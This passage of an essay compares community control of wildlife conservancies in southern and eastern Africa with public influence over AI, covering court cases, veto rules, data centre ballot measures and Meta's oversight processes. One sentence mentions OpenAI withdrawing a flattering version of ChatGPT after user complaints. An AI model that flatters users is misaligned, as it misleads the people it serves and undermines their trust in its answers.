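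The ruling upheld the residents' right to take part in the decision but did not establish what most of them would have decided. Mongabay's *Kenyan court orders two community wildlife conservancies shut down* (2025) reports that NRT's supporters in Isiolo protested and promised to appeal. A properly run vote might have approved the conservancies.

NRT then asked the same judges to suspend the ruling until the appeal. Nation.Africa's *Blow to Northern Rangelands' quest for Isiolo conservancies* lists what NRT's chief executive, Tom Lalampaa, said residents would lose: a borehole that supplied more than 15,000 users, a health centre with a maternity wing, and bursaries for about 1,360 students. The judges refused, saying they had heard nothing about these projects during the trial and that suspending the ruling would allow unconstitutional acts to continue. Their refusal did not decide the appeal.

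If Lalampaa's list is accurate, it shows how hard it can be to leave a programme after several years. A herder might reject the conservancy and its rangers but still need the borehole. For residents to have a real choice about leaving, someone else would have to be ready to pay for the water and the clinic.

After the Isiolo case, another Kenyan court revoked the title of the 76,602-acre Kamuthe conservancy in Garissa in September 2025, partly for lack of public participation, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025). The residents who sued said the conservancy had denied herders their grazing rights. Herders in Samburu have also sued to stop a conservancy and a lease of land to an investor. The court has heard five witnesses, according to Abdi's *Hearing of Samburu herders' case to stop wildlife conservancy*.

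### Refusing a contract

The Isiolo judges also pointed to a rule in Kenya's Community Land Act that lets communities refuse investors. An agreement between an investor and a community is valid only if two-thirds of the adult members approve it at an assembly that two-thirds of them attend.

The effect depends on how one reads the rule. Suppose a community has 900 adults, so at least 600 have to attend. If the agreement needs two-thirds of those present, 400 votes, or 44% of all adults, could be enough. If it needs two-thirds of all adults in the community, it takes 600 votes, so a meeting of 600 would have to be unanimous.

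On either reading, a minority can block the agreement. On the first reading, 201 votes against would defeat it at a meeting of 600. Opponents could also block it by staying at home, because the assembly could not decide anything if 301 adults were absent. The rule protects a minority that would lose its grazing, but it also counts people as refusing when they miss the meeting out of apathy or because it is a long walk away.

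Zimbabwe's wards have no such rule and can only put pressure on the council, as the residents of Masoka did. Namibia's conservancies sign their own contracts, so they can turn an operator down. They have much less power against people who want the land rather than the wildlife.

### Keeping herders and miners out

Indigenous San people collectively manage the N‡a Jaqna conservancy in north-eastern Namibia. *Fighting fences and land grabbers in the struggle for the commons* (Hebinck and Van Der Wulp, 2021) describes how livestock owners from other parts of the country, some wealthy and some not, fenced off land there in breach of the Communal Land Reform Act. In August 2013 the conservancy's committee asked the High Court to order 32 people to remove their fences and leave, and to order the authorities to remove the fences and livestock under the Act. According to the judgment published by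 NamibLII, an online library of Namibian law, these people had come in search of grazing.

The conservancy won its case in August 2016. The court gave 22 settlers 60 days to remove their fences and livestock, and police and land officials were overseeing the removal in 2017, according to Namibian Sun's *Tsumkwe West fences fall*. But Hebinck and Van Der Wulp reported in 2021 that the fences were still there and more illegal settlers had arrived. The settlers may have taken down some fences and left others, or put them back up after the police left.

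Namibian Sun's *Illegal settlers remain in conservancy* quotes the chairperson, Sarah Zungu, as saying that the conservancy had more than 2,000 San members but about 7,000 residents. On those figures, members were less than a third of the residents. If every resident could vote on who may stay, the people the court had told to leave might help outvote the people who had won the case.

The neighbouring conservancy of Nyae Nyae had a similar experience. Farmers from Gam, to the south, moved their herds onto its land in April 2009. Peaceful Societies' *Judge Orders Invaders Out of Ju/'hoansi Lands* (2018) reports that in August 2018 a judge ordered them to remove the livestock. By then they had had more than nine years of free grazing.

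In Salambala, in the Zambezi Region, the conservancy itself tried to evict more than 1,200 villagers from an area reserved for wild animals. allAfrica's *Namibia* reports that the High Court ruled against the conservancy in August 2025, because the villagers had lived there since 1972 and the conservancy dated only from 1998. A full right to exclude would have let the conservancy remove them. The court was probably right to protect them, but anyone who supports such rights for N‡a Jaqna needs a rule that distinguishes the two cases. The rule could use the date people arrived, though that becomes harder to apply fairly the longer an illegal settler stays.

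Conservancies have even less control over mining. Namibia's constitution gives the state ownership of minerals that nobody else lawfully owns, and the mines ministry issues the licences. In the Kunene Region, the Doro !Nawas and Uibasen Twyfelfontein conservancies have gone to court to fight plans for tin mining, together with a traditional authority and a tour company, Ultimate Safaris. They obtained an interdict in August 2024, and later said that planned blasting at the Goantagab mine would break it. Kaimbi reports in *High Court gives Goantagab green light to mine* that a judge struck their urgent application from the roll for lack of urgency and ordered them to pay the legal costs of the mine's owner, Timoteus Mashuna, including fees for three lawyers.

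Other rulings have gone the conservancies' way. *Court order against road construction to tin mine near Khorixas* (Steynberg, 2025) describes a case in which the judge did accept that two conservancies' application was urgent. On 15 December 2025 the High Court set aside an appeal by Mashuna as procedurally invalid and ordered him to pay costs, according to Namibian Sun's *Court dismisses Mashuna's appeal in Kunene mining row*.

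In such cases the judges decided questions like whether an application was urgent or an appeal valid, not whether the residents wanted a tin mine. A conservancy can delay a miner who makes a legal mistake if it can pay its lawyers and risk having to pay the other side's. But a miner with the right papers could go ahead even if every member objected.

### Free, prior and informed consent

The international legal standard for such decisions is free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if people give it without threats or bribes, prior if they give it before the authorities approve the project, and informed if they understand how the project will affect them. Consulting residents after work has begun is too late to meet this standard, whatever they say.

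A duty to seek a community's consent does not always give the community a veto. Under Article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), governments must consult indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before approving projects on their land. A government that consults in good faith and is still refused has arguably done what the article requires. Article 10 is stricter and forbids relocating people without their consent.

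James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, wrote in 2009 that the Declaration does not give them a general veto. But Anaya thought there was a strong presumption that a project directly and significantly affecting their lives or land should not go ahead without their consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further in 2007. In a case the Saramaka people brought against Suriname, it required consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

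The Declaration is not a binding treaty, and Kenya abstained when the UN voted on it, though the Isiolo judgment cites it. It also covers only indigenous peoples, such as the San of N‡a Jaqna, so a town in Ohio cannot invoke it. Kenya's two-thirds rule covers fewer decisions but protects them more firmly, because an agreement made without the vote has no legal force.

### The case against vetoes

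Vetoes become harder to live with as more groups hold them. Suppose a wildlife corridor needs the consent of ten villages, and each is 90% likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance that all ten agree is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Some villages may also refuse in order to get a better deal. If the corridor would earn US$100,000 a year and nine villages have signed, the tenth can demand most of the money, because the others get nothing without it. Every village therefore has a reason to sign last. If only eight villages had to agree, the chance of success would rise to about 93% and no single village could hold out for most of the money. But up to two villages might have to live with a corridor they had rejected.

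A community's refusal can also hurt its neighbours. A power line might benefit each of five towns by US$2 million but impose US$5 million in noise and lost land on the town with the substation. The line would be worth US$5 million overall, yet every town would refuse to host the substation because it would lose US$3 million by doing so. If the other four paid the host US$1 million each, all five would end up US$1 million ahead. The veto is useful here because the other towns would have to pay the host enough for it to agree. It does harm only if they cannot reach a deal, for example because one of them waits for the others to pay.

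The most serious objection is that leaders may refuse on behalf of people who would have agreed. Chief Malama's attempt to stop the first cash payout in Zambia's Luangwa Valley was in effect a veto by one man. A chief who can block a lodge can also ask the company for a bribe to allow it. Since a refusal keeps things as they are, it tends to favour people who are already doing well. Large cattle owners, for example, may vote down a wildlife zone that would have brought jobs to poorer neighbours.

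These are good reasons to decide carefully who holds a veto, but they do not justify leaving the veto with a council or ministry. Officials can also hold out for a bribe and impose burdens on people who never agreed to them. A secret ballot of all adults, with a deadline, would at least make it harder for a leader to refuse on their behalf.

### Votes on data centres

Some American towns have refused the data centres that AI runs on. The comparison with decisions about wildlife is an inference, but the two kinds of decision have a lot in common. A company wants to use a particular place, some residents would gain jobs or tax revenue, and others would bear the noise and the demand for water.

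On 3 November 2026, 10 states had a total of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters favoured restriction in 40 of them. Ohio alone had 21, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Not all of these votes amounted to a veto. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) breaks them down for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, and they can be grouped as follows.

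| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules or financial guarantees | 3 |
| Required voters' approval for large projects | 2 |
| Rejected rezoning, a new land use or negotiating terms | 6 |
| Opposed data centres in non-binding votes | 9 |
| Rejected extra review of industrial projects | 1 |

The two measures that require voters' approval come closest to a lasting veto. In Grove City, Ohio, Bonatesta reports, a development now needs voters' approval if it exceeds 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power, or half a million gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a data centre on one particular site needs their approval if it costs more than US$450 million. Unlike a ban, such a rule lets a town say yes if the offer is good enough.

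Residents of Trenton, Ohio, found it much harder to refuse a project that had already begun. In 2025 the city changed its zoning to allow data centres and approved one of nearly a million square feet. The following July, residents petitioned for a ban. The city council rejected the petition because it had only 336 valid signatures, and the council said it needed 820, or 10% of registered voters. The state's Supreme Court ruled that it needed signatures equal to only 10% of the 1,277 votes cast in the last city election, which is 128 according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026).

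About 80% of voters in Trenton approved an amendment that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts. Prologis was planning one that would use 250 megawatts, and it sued the city on 12 November, nine days after the vote (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). Prologis argues that a new rule cannot cancel permits it already held, and says it has spent more than US$42 million. Work on the site was continuing (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*).

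The city says it will defend the lawsuit. But residents have asked to join the case because they think the city and Prologis "share a common goal" (Nissley 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*). Their suspicion is understandable, since the city approved the project and the council tried to keep the ban off the ballot. They are in a similar position to a ward that must rely on its district council to enforce a lease.

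Prologis also has a reasonable argument. If a community could cancel any permit at any time, few companies would build there, and a Namibian conservancy that could cancel a lodge's contract overnight would probably never get a lodge. This is a good reason to ask residents before issuing the first permit. The argument is less persuasive against Trenton's voters, because the city did not ask them.

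Timing also mattered in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where planners voted 5–0 to approve a data centre despite new zoning rules because the developers had applied under the old ones, Giella reports. *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure* (Shakur, 2026) reports that the court kept one restriction in Wilmington off the ballot in September. In November, though, the city's voters rejected four rezonings that would have allowed data centres. As in Saline Township, Michigan, a refusal may only be the start of a negotiation. Other developers have accused local officials of exceeding their authority, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

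### San Francisco's surveillance law

A city can also refuse a technology by declining to buy it. In 2019 San Francisco passed a law that requires city departments to get approval from its elected council, the Board of Supervisors, before they acquire or use surveillance technology. Each department has to publish a policy on what the technology is for and who can see the data. The law also banned the city's own use of facial recognition.

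The ban stopped the police from running facial recognition searches themselves, but not from asking outside agencies to run them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the police had requested at least five such searches since the ban, and that none had produced a match. When the police sought live access to privately owned cameras under the approval rule in 2022, the supervisors voted 7–4 to allow it, but only as a 15-month trial with conditions.

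In March 2024 the city's voters weakened the law by passing Proposition E, which lets the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. This was a democratic decision, but a year is long enough for a department to come to depend on a system, and a council is in a weaker position when it has to remove a system than when it has to approve one first. The law worked reasonably well when departments bought technology openly and badly when they borrowed it. Borrowing is a particular problem with software, because a department can use a search without owning the system that runs it.

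### No veto over a model's values

The public has no comparable power over the values of an AI model. In Trenton, 128 signatures were enough to force a vote on a building, but no petition, however large, would oblige OpenAI to hold a vote on a rule in its Model Spec or Anthropic to hold one on its constitution. Legislatures can restrict what models do, but users and other people affected by a model cannot reject a rule themselves.

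Each of the four powers has a partial counterpart in AI. Residents can ask their county not to adopt a model, as members of the Snohomish County assembly could have done, but the council decides. A hospital can turn down a contract for an AI system, though its patients usually cannot. A town can keep out a data centre, but the company can build it elsewhere, and the town's residents will still encounter its models at work or at the bank. Users can withdraw by closing their accounts, but job applicants cannot avoid an employer's screening software. Users' complaints led OpenAI to remove the flattering version of ChatGPT, but the company could have kept it.

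A veto over a model's rules would be harder to design than a veto over a building. If a town refuses a data centre, the land stays as it is, but if the public rejects a rule on how a model should discuss abortion, the model will still have to respond somehow when people ask about it. Some people would object even if it declined to answer. Letting the public veto changes could avoid this problem, because the old rule would stay in force until a new one passed. This would work for defaults that the company wanted to revise, but it would also protect bad rules already in place.

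Hold-outs would be a bigger problem too. If 20 countries each had a veto, and each independently had a 90% chance of accepting a given rule, the rule would have a 12% chance of passing. Anthropic's 2023 experiment used a weaker form of veto, a scoring method that let either of two opinion groups block a rule, and it left the most divisive questions unanswered.

A public veto over particular uses would avoid much of this difficulty. Parents in a school district could refuse an AI tutor without deciding how the model should behave for anyone else, and its schools could keep teaching as before. The parents would need to vote before the district signed the contract, because a district that had already dismissed its human tutors would depend on the AI much as people in Isiolo depended on NRT's borehole.

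## What makes shared control last or fail?

A community can win a right to refuse, or a share of the income, and later lose it. Since 2000 the wildlife programmes of southern Africa have gone through an economic collapse, a hunting ban, foreign restrictions on hunting trophies, a pandemic and cuts in aid. The part that failed first differed from one shock to the next.

| Shock | What failed first | What lasted |
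|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe's crisis and loss of aid, from 2000 | Outside support, followed by some village committees and the value of payments | The councils' legal rights and much of their hunting income |
| Botswana's hunting ban, 2014–2019 | The right to sell hunts, followed by most of the income | The community trusts and their lodge leases |
| US limits on elephant trophies, from 2014 | Income | Rights and hunting quotas |
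| Collapse of tourism in 2020 | Income from lodges and hunters together | Legal rights and, according to supporters, wildlife protection |

### Zimbabwe after 2000

Donors gave CAMPFIRE about US$30 million, while the councils earned about US$20 million from wildlife between 1989 and 2001. Some of the aid covered the one-off cost of starting a national programme. But it also paid for the NGO staff who trained and oversaw village committees, and nobody took over paying them when the donors left.

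Balint and Mashinya date the donors' departure to 2000. Mudzengi, Gandiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Towards sustainable community conservation in tropical savanna ecosystems*, date it to 2003, perhaps because different donors left at different times. During the same years the government seized most white-owned farms and the economy collapsed. Rihoy and Maguranyanga (2007), in *Devolution and democratisation of natural resource management in southern Africa*, report that national output fell by 30% between 2000 and 2003 and that inflation later passed 4,500%.

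Hunting income seems to have held up surprisingly well through the crisis. By Frost and Bond's totals, the councils earned about US$1.6 million a year up to 2001 and roughly US$2 million a year over the next five years, though official exchange rates make dollar figures from the crisis unreliable.

The money lost its value on the way to the villages. Households received their dividends six months to a year after the hunts. At 4,500% inflation, goods that cost one Zimbabwean dollar would cost 46 a year later, so after t years a payment would keep this share of its value:

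1 ÷ 46ᵗ

After six months the money would be worth about 15% of its original value, and after a year about 2%. The councils received it first and could spend it sooner. They also had little else to tax, which gave them another reason to hold on to it. The councils kept their legal rights through the crisis, while the villages had no such rights.

Mudzengi and colleagues nevertheless describe the tourism venture in Mahenye as resilient. Residents also sold crops, handicrafts and palm wine, and one of the two academics interviewed thought that having several sources of income had stopped them from giving up at the first slump in tourism. But the venture survived partly as a business that the chief's family had captured. Poaching also did not rise much after 2000, which Mudzengi and colleagues attribute to stronger law enforcement. Wildlife can evidently survive the failure of benefit-sharing,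 at least for a time.

### Botswana's hunting ban

Botswana's village trusts had sold their yearly hunting quotas to safari companies since the 1990s. In January 2014 the government banned hunting except on private game ranches, citing falling numbers of several species. However, buffalo, zebra and elephants had increased, and by 2012 the country had about 207,500 elephants, roughly four times as many as in 1992.

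By law, the minister could ban hunting for no more than 12 months at a time, but the government renewed the ban every year until 2018. For *The impact of wildlife hunting prohibition on the rural livelihoods*, Blackie (2019) surveyed 101 household heads in five villages. Only 6% agreed that the government had consulted them, while 66% said it had "merely informed" them. The minister had described the process in similar terms, as "prior notice and facilitation".

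The Chobe Enclave trust's yearly income rose from 464,000 pula in 1997 to 6.37 million in 2013, then fell 90% to 623,000 pula in 2014. The hunting ban did not cancel lodge leases, so the trust kept some income, but by 2016 it had dismissed about 20 guides, trackers and skinners and was preparing to dismiss 35 more staff. The Gazette's *How Safari Hunting Ban Affects Rural Economies* quotes estimates by Joseph Mbaiwa, a tourism researcher at the University of Botswana, that community programmes in the Okavango Delta lost about 7 million pula and 200 jobs, and those in surrounding villages lost 7.5 million pula and 105 jobs.

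Households had lost less than the trusts. Villagers told Blackie that little of the money had ever reached them, and that they mainly missed the game meat and the work. In Sankuyo, 44% of household heads said the hunting ban had cost their community jobs. Half of all respondents now lived mainly on a government drought-relief programme. San elders in Gudigwa said they could no longer teach their children to track and hunt.

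The trusts were badly prepared for other kinds of business. Safari companies had run the hunts, kept the accounts and done the marketing, while the trusts collected rent. The standard contracts were supposed to run in sequence for one, one, three, five and five years, which would have given a community 15 years to learn the trade. Villagers said the companies had avoided teaching them to keep them from taking over. Photographic tourism needs more capital than hunting and takes longer to make a profit, so villagers expected outsiders to run that too.

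Botswana's government lifted its trophy hunting ban in 2019. *Botswana Communities' Adaptive Capacity to the Lifting of a Trophy Hunting Ban*, based on 54 interviews in Mababe, Sankuyo and the Chobe Enclave, found that communities responded in different ways. By 2025 the Chobe trust had income from hunting, photographic concessions, a lodge, a shop, a tractor and brick-making, according to the government newspaper Daily News. Mmegi's *Community trusts rise from hunting ban ashes* reports that other trusts still struggled with exploitative middlemen and corrupt trustees.

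### Losing customers abroad

A foreign government can cut a community's income without touching its rights. In April 2014 the US Fish and Wildlife Service suspended imports of elephant trophies from Zimbabwe. The councils could still sell elephant hunts, but American clients could not take the tusks home. Between 1989 and 2001, hunting had brought in 89% of CAMPFIRE's income and elephants at least 60% of the hunting revenue:

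0.89 × 0.60 ≈ 53%

A decision made in Washington therefore put about half of the programme's income at risk. The loss would have been smaller, because other hunters could still come and Americans could hunt other species. In 2018 the agency switched to judging applications one at a time. British MPs approved an import ban in 2023, but it did not become law. Belgium's parliament voted in 2024 to ban trophies from many threatened species.

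Voters in these countries have a fair claim to decide what they import. But they don't live with the elephants, and the people who do can't vote on the rule. Even a village with full rights over its wildlife would face this problem.

In 2020 the pandemic kept photographers and hunters away from Namibia's conservancies. Forecasts that year put the loss at about N$60 million in tourism income, plus N$65 million in wages. The government and donors set up an emergency fund to help the conservancies keep going. The conservancies kept their legal rights, and by 2023 tourism was bringing in N$111 million.

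Four conservation practitioners argued in a commentary for Mongabay that community areas coped well with the pandemic, with almost no funding and no increase in poaching. They think protecting such areas costs US$280–350 per square kilometre a year, compared with US$800 or more in most African national parks. All four work in community conservation, and they give no figures for poaching during the pandemic. Where relief money paid the guards, as in Namibia, we can't tell from the pandemic how long they would have worked without pay.

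### How governments take authority back

Botswana's government had tried to regain control of the trusts long before the ban. Rihoy and Maguranyanga, whose study drew on more than 100 interviews in each country, trace the attempt to a 2001 circular that would have given district councils control of the trusts' money. A national forum of trusts, NGOs and companies persuaded the ministry to withdraw it. Foreign donors left in 2003, and some of the NGOs in the forum collapsed or turned to other work. When the forum lobbied on much the same issue in 2005, a senior official dismissed the forum as a "special interest group". A 2007 policy let communities keep 35% of the income from concessions and hunting quotas and sent 65% to a national fund.

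The programme had little political support. An American aid project had introduced it, and wildlife officials nicknamed it "something for the white people". Its designers had seen CAMPFIRE's councils keep the money, so they gave district councils little part in the programme. That left few local politicians with a reason to defend it. MPs from diamond areas asked why villages could keep the income from elephants when diamond revenue belonged to the whole nation. The comparison has some force, but elephants, unlike diamonds, eat crops.

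The trusts' own failures also gave their critics arguments against them. Of the six trusts in Ngamiland district that had partnerships with safari companies, five had been unaccountable to their members at some point. Khwai's trust could not account for more than 2 million of its 5.5 million pula. Two others, Sankuyo and Mababe, improved under new leaders, but politicians who wanted central control had no incentive to mention these improvements.

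Zimbabwe's government had less authority to take back because it had never given legal rights to anyone below the councils. Rihoy and Maguranyanga think this compromise helped CAMPFIRE survive by giving politicians at every level a stake in the programme. Like Ribot, they prefer working through elected councils to bypassing them. But a council with a stake in wildlife income has as much reason to protect its share from the villages as from the national government.

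Both countries passed new laws in 2025 that offer communities legal standing but let the state withdraw it. Botswana's parliament approved its law by 22 votes to three (Daily News' *MPs approve CBNRM and range resources Bills*, 2025), and it came into force on 12 January 2026 (Botswana Laws' *Community Based Natural Resources Management Act*, 2025). According to FAOLEX's *Community Based Natural Resources Management Act, 2025* (2025), a summary by the UN's food agency, a registered community organisation can now own property, sign contracts and go to court. A new government department can demand its records and investigate it, and the organisation can lose its registration if it breaks the law or its own constitution. The minister appoints the national board that hears appeals in disputes within these organisations.

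Daily News' *Minister pleads for adoption of CBNRM Bill* (2025) reports that the environment minister, Wynter Mmolotsi, justified these powers by accusing some trustees of spending the money on allowances, meetings and lawyers. The manager of the Chobe trust hoped the bill would end maladministration, but 49 trusts rejected several of its clauses, as The Gazette's *Community Trusts Reject CBNRM Bill* reports. The history of the Ngamiland trusts supports both sides, since most of them did go wrong, but the two that recovered did so under new local leaders and without these powers.

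Zimbabwe's law makes every rural district council the authority over wildlife in its area. A body that manages a community's delegated rights can now sue and be sued, but the text passed by the Parliament of Zimbabwe limits what those rights are worth:

- Chiefs, village heads or councillors make the application, and residents cannot apply on their own.
- The area must cover between 1,000 and 10,000 hectares.
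- At least 20% of the revenue is reserved for the council.
- The minister can suspend a council's rights for up to six months, but can cancel a community's rights altogether.

The programme's two best-known wards, Mahenye (about 21,000 hectares) and Kanyurira (about 40,000), exceed the size limit, so each could apply for only part of its land as a single unit. The minister must give 30 days' notice and reasons before cancelling a community's rights. Anyone with an interest can ask a court to review the decision, but the court can only uphold it or send it back to the minister.

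### The programmes in 2026

CAMPFIRE still exists, though with much less money and attention than in the 1990s. In *Progressing Community-Based Natural Resource Management in Zimbabwe*, Harrison, Dzigirai and colleagues summarise a 2014 workshop in Harare whose participants blamed the decline on councils and state agencies passing the burdens of conservation to villages while keeping control of the income. They also noted a shift towards projects that sell carbon credits from protected forests. Communities have since organised separately from the councils. In May 2024, leaders from eight districts asked for and received help to study the wildlife bill before the parliamentary hearings, according to Darwin Initiative's *Amplifying community voices in conservation* (2024).

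Hunters have returned to Zimbabwe, and safari operators forecast that hunting would earn US$50 million in 2025, up from US$40 million the year before, according to The Herald. The figure covers state and private land as well as communal areas, so it does not show how much villages receive.

Namibia's programme is larger and in better shape, with more than 700 game and forest guards, but it was still vulnerable when the US government froze foreign aid in early 2025. Steynberg's *Namibia's wildlife faces threats amid US funding freeze* reports that the freeze threatened work to protect elephants, black rhinos and pangolins. In Kenya, the freeze forced the Northern Rangelands Trust to cut its budgets and staff. Newsline's *Northern Kenya's conservancies withstand funding shock in defining 2025 test* reports that the trust's 47 conservancies held together, but it relies largely on the trust's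 own account.

Namibia has found an alternative to yearly grants. In May 2026 the government and its partners secured N$1 billion in long-term finance, according to the Community Conservation Fund of Namibia's *Namibia Secures N$1 Billion Conservation Financing Milestone* (2026). Part of it will go into an endowment, a fund that pays out investment income and keeps its capital. If half the money went into the endowment and it paid out 4% a year, it would provide N$20 million annually. That is about N$230,000 for each of the 87 conservancies, enough for about six jobs at the programme's average 2023 wage.

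An endowment cannot replace lost animals, and participants at a June 2025 workshop heard that wildlife in the north-west was still declining, according to WWF Namibia's *Newsletter June July 2025* (2025). The conservancies' legal position may also change, because Namibia has spent about two decades drafting a new wildlife law.

### Legal rights, varied income or outside support?

Rights are somewhat safer when they are written into law. Rihoy and Maguranyanga warned in 2007 that officials could easily remove the rights of Botswana's communities, because those rights rested on leases rather than legislation. In 2014 the government took away their hunting rights. Namibia's conservancies, whose rights Parliament wrote into law in 1996, have kept theirs through every shock since.

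Zimbabwe is the main case against the view that legal rights make shared control last. The law gave rights to the councils, and the councils kept them, but a household in Mahenye still had its dividend fall to three cents. Botswana is a weaker example of the danger of informal rights than it looks, because the minister imposed the ban under a 1992 wildlife law and might have had the same power over communities with rights under that law. Legislation makes it harder to take rights away quietly, but it does not guarantee that anyone benefits from them.

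A community trust's income is safer when no single event can stop all of it. If the Chobe trust had earned half its income from lodges in 2014, the hunting ban would have cost it about half its income instead of 90%. But in 2020 lodges and hunting failed together, because both depended on foreigners being able to fly in. Brick-making or an endowment would have been more useful that year than a second lodge. More variety isn't always safer, since hunting alone proved more reliable than ordinary tourism during Zimbabwe's crisis.

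Botswana provides the best evidence that communities need organisations to speak for them. The forum stopped the government's circular in 2001 with donor backing, but failed in 2005 after the donors had left. Its support for communities lasted only as long as the foreign money, so it was itself one of the things that failed. Sankuyo and Mababe, however, improved their leadership at about the time the donors withdrew. In Zimbabwe, US$30 million in aid and a national association did not extend the rights beyond the councils to communities.

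Good local management is not enough either. Cgaecgae, the only one of the six Ngamiland trusts to stay accountable throughout, earned nothing after 2003 because safari companies found it difficult to work with and none would buy its quota.

Namibia has had all three advantages, so it is hard to say which of them explains its record. It has also had a stable government, no hyperinflation and continuous foreign support. The new endowment will test whether the programme can manage with less aid, but the conservancies have never had to manage without aid.

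### Which AI consultations have lasted?

A consultation on AI can also end when its sponsor loses interest, though the comparison with wildlife programmes is an inference. Anthropic's 2023 experiment and OpenAI's 2025 study each appear to have run only once in that form. Meta has run two processes for longer, and a group of non-profit organisations is trying to establish another.

| Process | Has it continued? | Who pays | Who can end it |
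|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forums | Several rounds since 2022 | Meta | Meta, by not holding another |
| Oversight Board | Cases since 2020 | Meta, through a trust | Meta can stop adding money, but cannot take back what it gave |
| Citizens' Track on AI | Events and workshops in 2026 | Unclear | Its organisers, while governments can ignore it |

Meta ran its first large Community Forum in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In a 2023 forum, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave, and Meta held another forum on AI in 2024. Participants answer the same survey before and after they read background material, discuss it in small online groups and question experts. Repeating the forums lets organisers improve the method but gives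 participants no more power, because Meta chooses the subject and nothing obliges it to follow the results or hold another forum.

In 2025 the Stanford lab brought Meta and other companies, including Cohere and Oracle, together for a joint forum on AI agents. Sharing the cost makes the process less likely to end if one company leaves. Cost sharing would not help if the whole industry lost interest at once, much as having a second lodge did not help conservancies in 2020.

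Meta's Oversight Board has more secure funding. Meta put US$130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and added US$150 million in 2022. The board's members are appointed experts, not members of the public, and they rule on whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts. Meta has agreed to carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law, but the board can only recommend changes to general rules. In February 2024 the board criticised Meta's rules on manipulated video as incoherent, and Meta then announced that it would label more AI-generated content.

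Secure funding has not given the board a say in all of Meta's important decisions. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily. Like Zimbabwe's councils, the board kept its formal rights, but these did not cover the larger decision.

The organisers of the Citizens' Track on AI want governments to include community assemblies in international talks on AI. The project does not depend on an AI developer. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is the interim secretariat, and more than 30 organisations support the project. In July 2026 the organisers launched a report and published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance. In September they held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

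No company can shut the project down, but the project has no formal role in the talks it wants to influence. The secretariat may also pass to another organisation. If governments refused to admit them, the supporters could keep running local assemblies, but they would then have to find their own money and persuade people to attend without being able to promise that anyone in power would listen.

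## How AI differs from wildlife on shared land

Comparing AI with elephants makes sense only if the two are alike in ways that affect how people can govern them. Researchers who study shared resources can test for some of these similarities using the definition of a common-pool resource.

### What counts as a common-pool resource

A common-pool resource is hard to fence off, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to anyone else. An elephant herd is a common-pool resource because it wanders across many villages' land, and once a paying hunter has shot a bull in one village, no other village can sell a hunt for it. Ostrom (2008), in *Challenge of Common Pool Resources*, distinguished such resources from knowledge and the digital world, where access is also hard to limit but one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others.

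The parts of AI differ greatly on this test. In the table, "weights" means the numbers that store what a model has learned.

| Part of AI | Hard to keep people out? | Does use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's chatbot | No, the company can close accounts | Hardly, except when its servers are busy |
| A model with downloadable weights | Yes, after release | No |
| Computer chips | No | Yes |
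| Public text used for training | Mostly | No |
| Groundwater for cooling data centres | Often, since neighbours can pump it too | Yes |

Only the groundwater clearly passes both halves of the test, and a chatbot passes neither. Quotas and patrols stop residents from killing too many animals, but nobody has to ration a chatbot's answers to keep them from running out. Some users misuse chatbots, for example to run scams, but a community that wanted a say in AI would mainly have to watch the company that runs the chatbot.

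The findings about councils and chiefs do not depend on elephants being scarce. Zimbabwe's councils could keep hunting money because they received it first, and they could have done the same with income from a toll road.

### The case for treating AI as a commons

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that communities could manage five layers of AI as commons: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including the tests and software that researchers share) and energy. Garrido-Merchán pairs each layer with each of Ostrom's eight design principles and uses the resulting 40-cell grid to describe ten kinds of institution. One is the data cooperative, whose members pool their personal data and decide together how to use it. Another is the open collaboration, such as the one that trained the language model BLOOM on a public supercomputer and released it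 under an open licence.

Computing power and energy are easy to include because people can run short of them. For the other layers, Garrido-Merchán relies on an argument that Ostrom and Charlotte Hess made in 2007. Copying a dataset does not use it up, but the labour needed to check, document and store it is limited. Use can also spoil something that anyone may copy. For example, a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do, stops being informative once developers have trained their models on its answers.

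Garrido-Merchán's argument is weakest for models. He accepts that weights do not run out, and points instead to the developer's power to choose how to release them. That is a good reason to care who makes the choice, but using a model does not leave less of it for anyone else. Garrido-Merchán also counts a resource as a commons if neglect or uncontrolled use would degrade it, a definition that would cover almost anything that needs upkeep, including a dictionary. *Commons at the Intersection of Peer Production, Citizen Science, and Big Data* (2014) assumes that people cannot use up knowledge and studies how they create and share it, so it does not need to show that a commons can degrade.

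Even so, *A Knowledge Producer's View on the Knowledge Commons* (2024) identifies attention as a resource that does run short, one that people need to produce and absorb knowledge and cannot save for later. Public input on AI, such as ranking chatbot answers, takes attention that people could otherwise give to other public matters, such as the school board.

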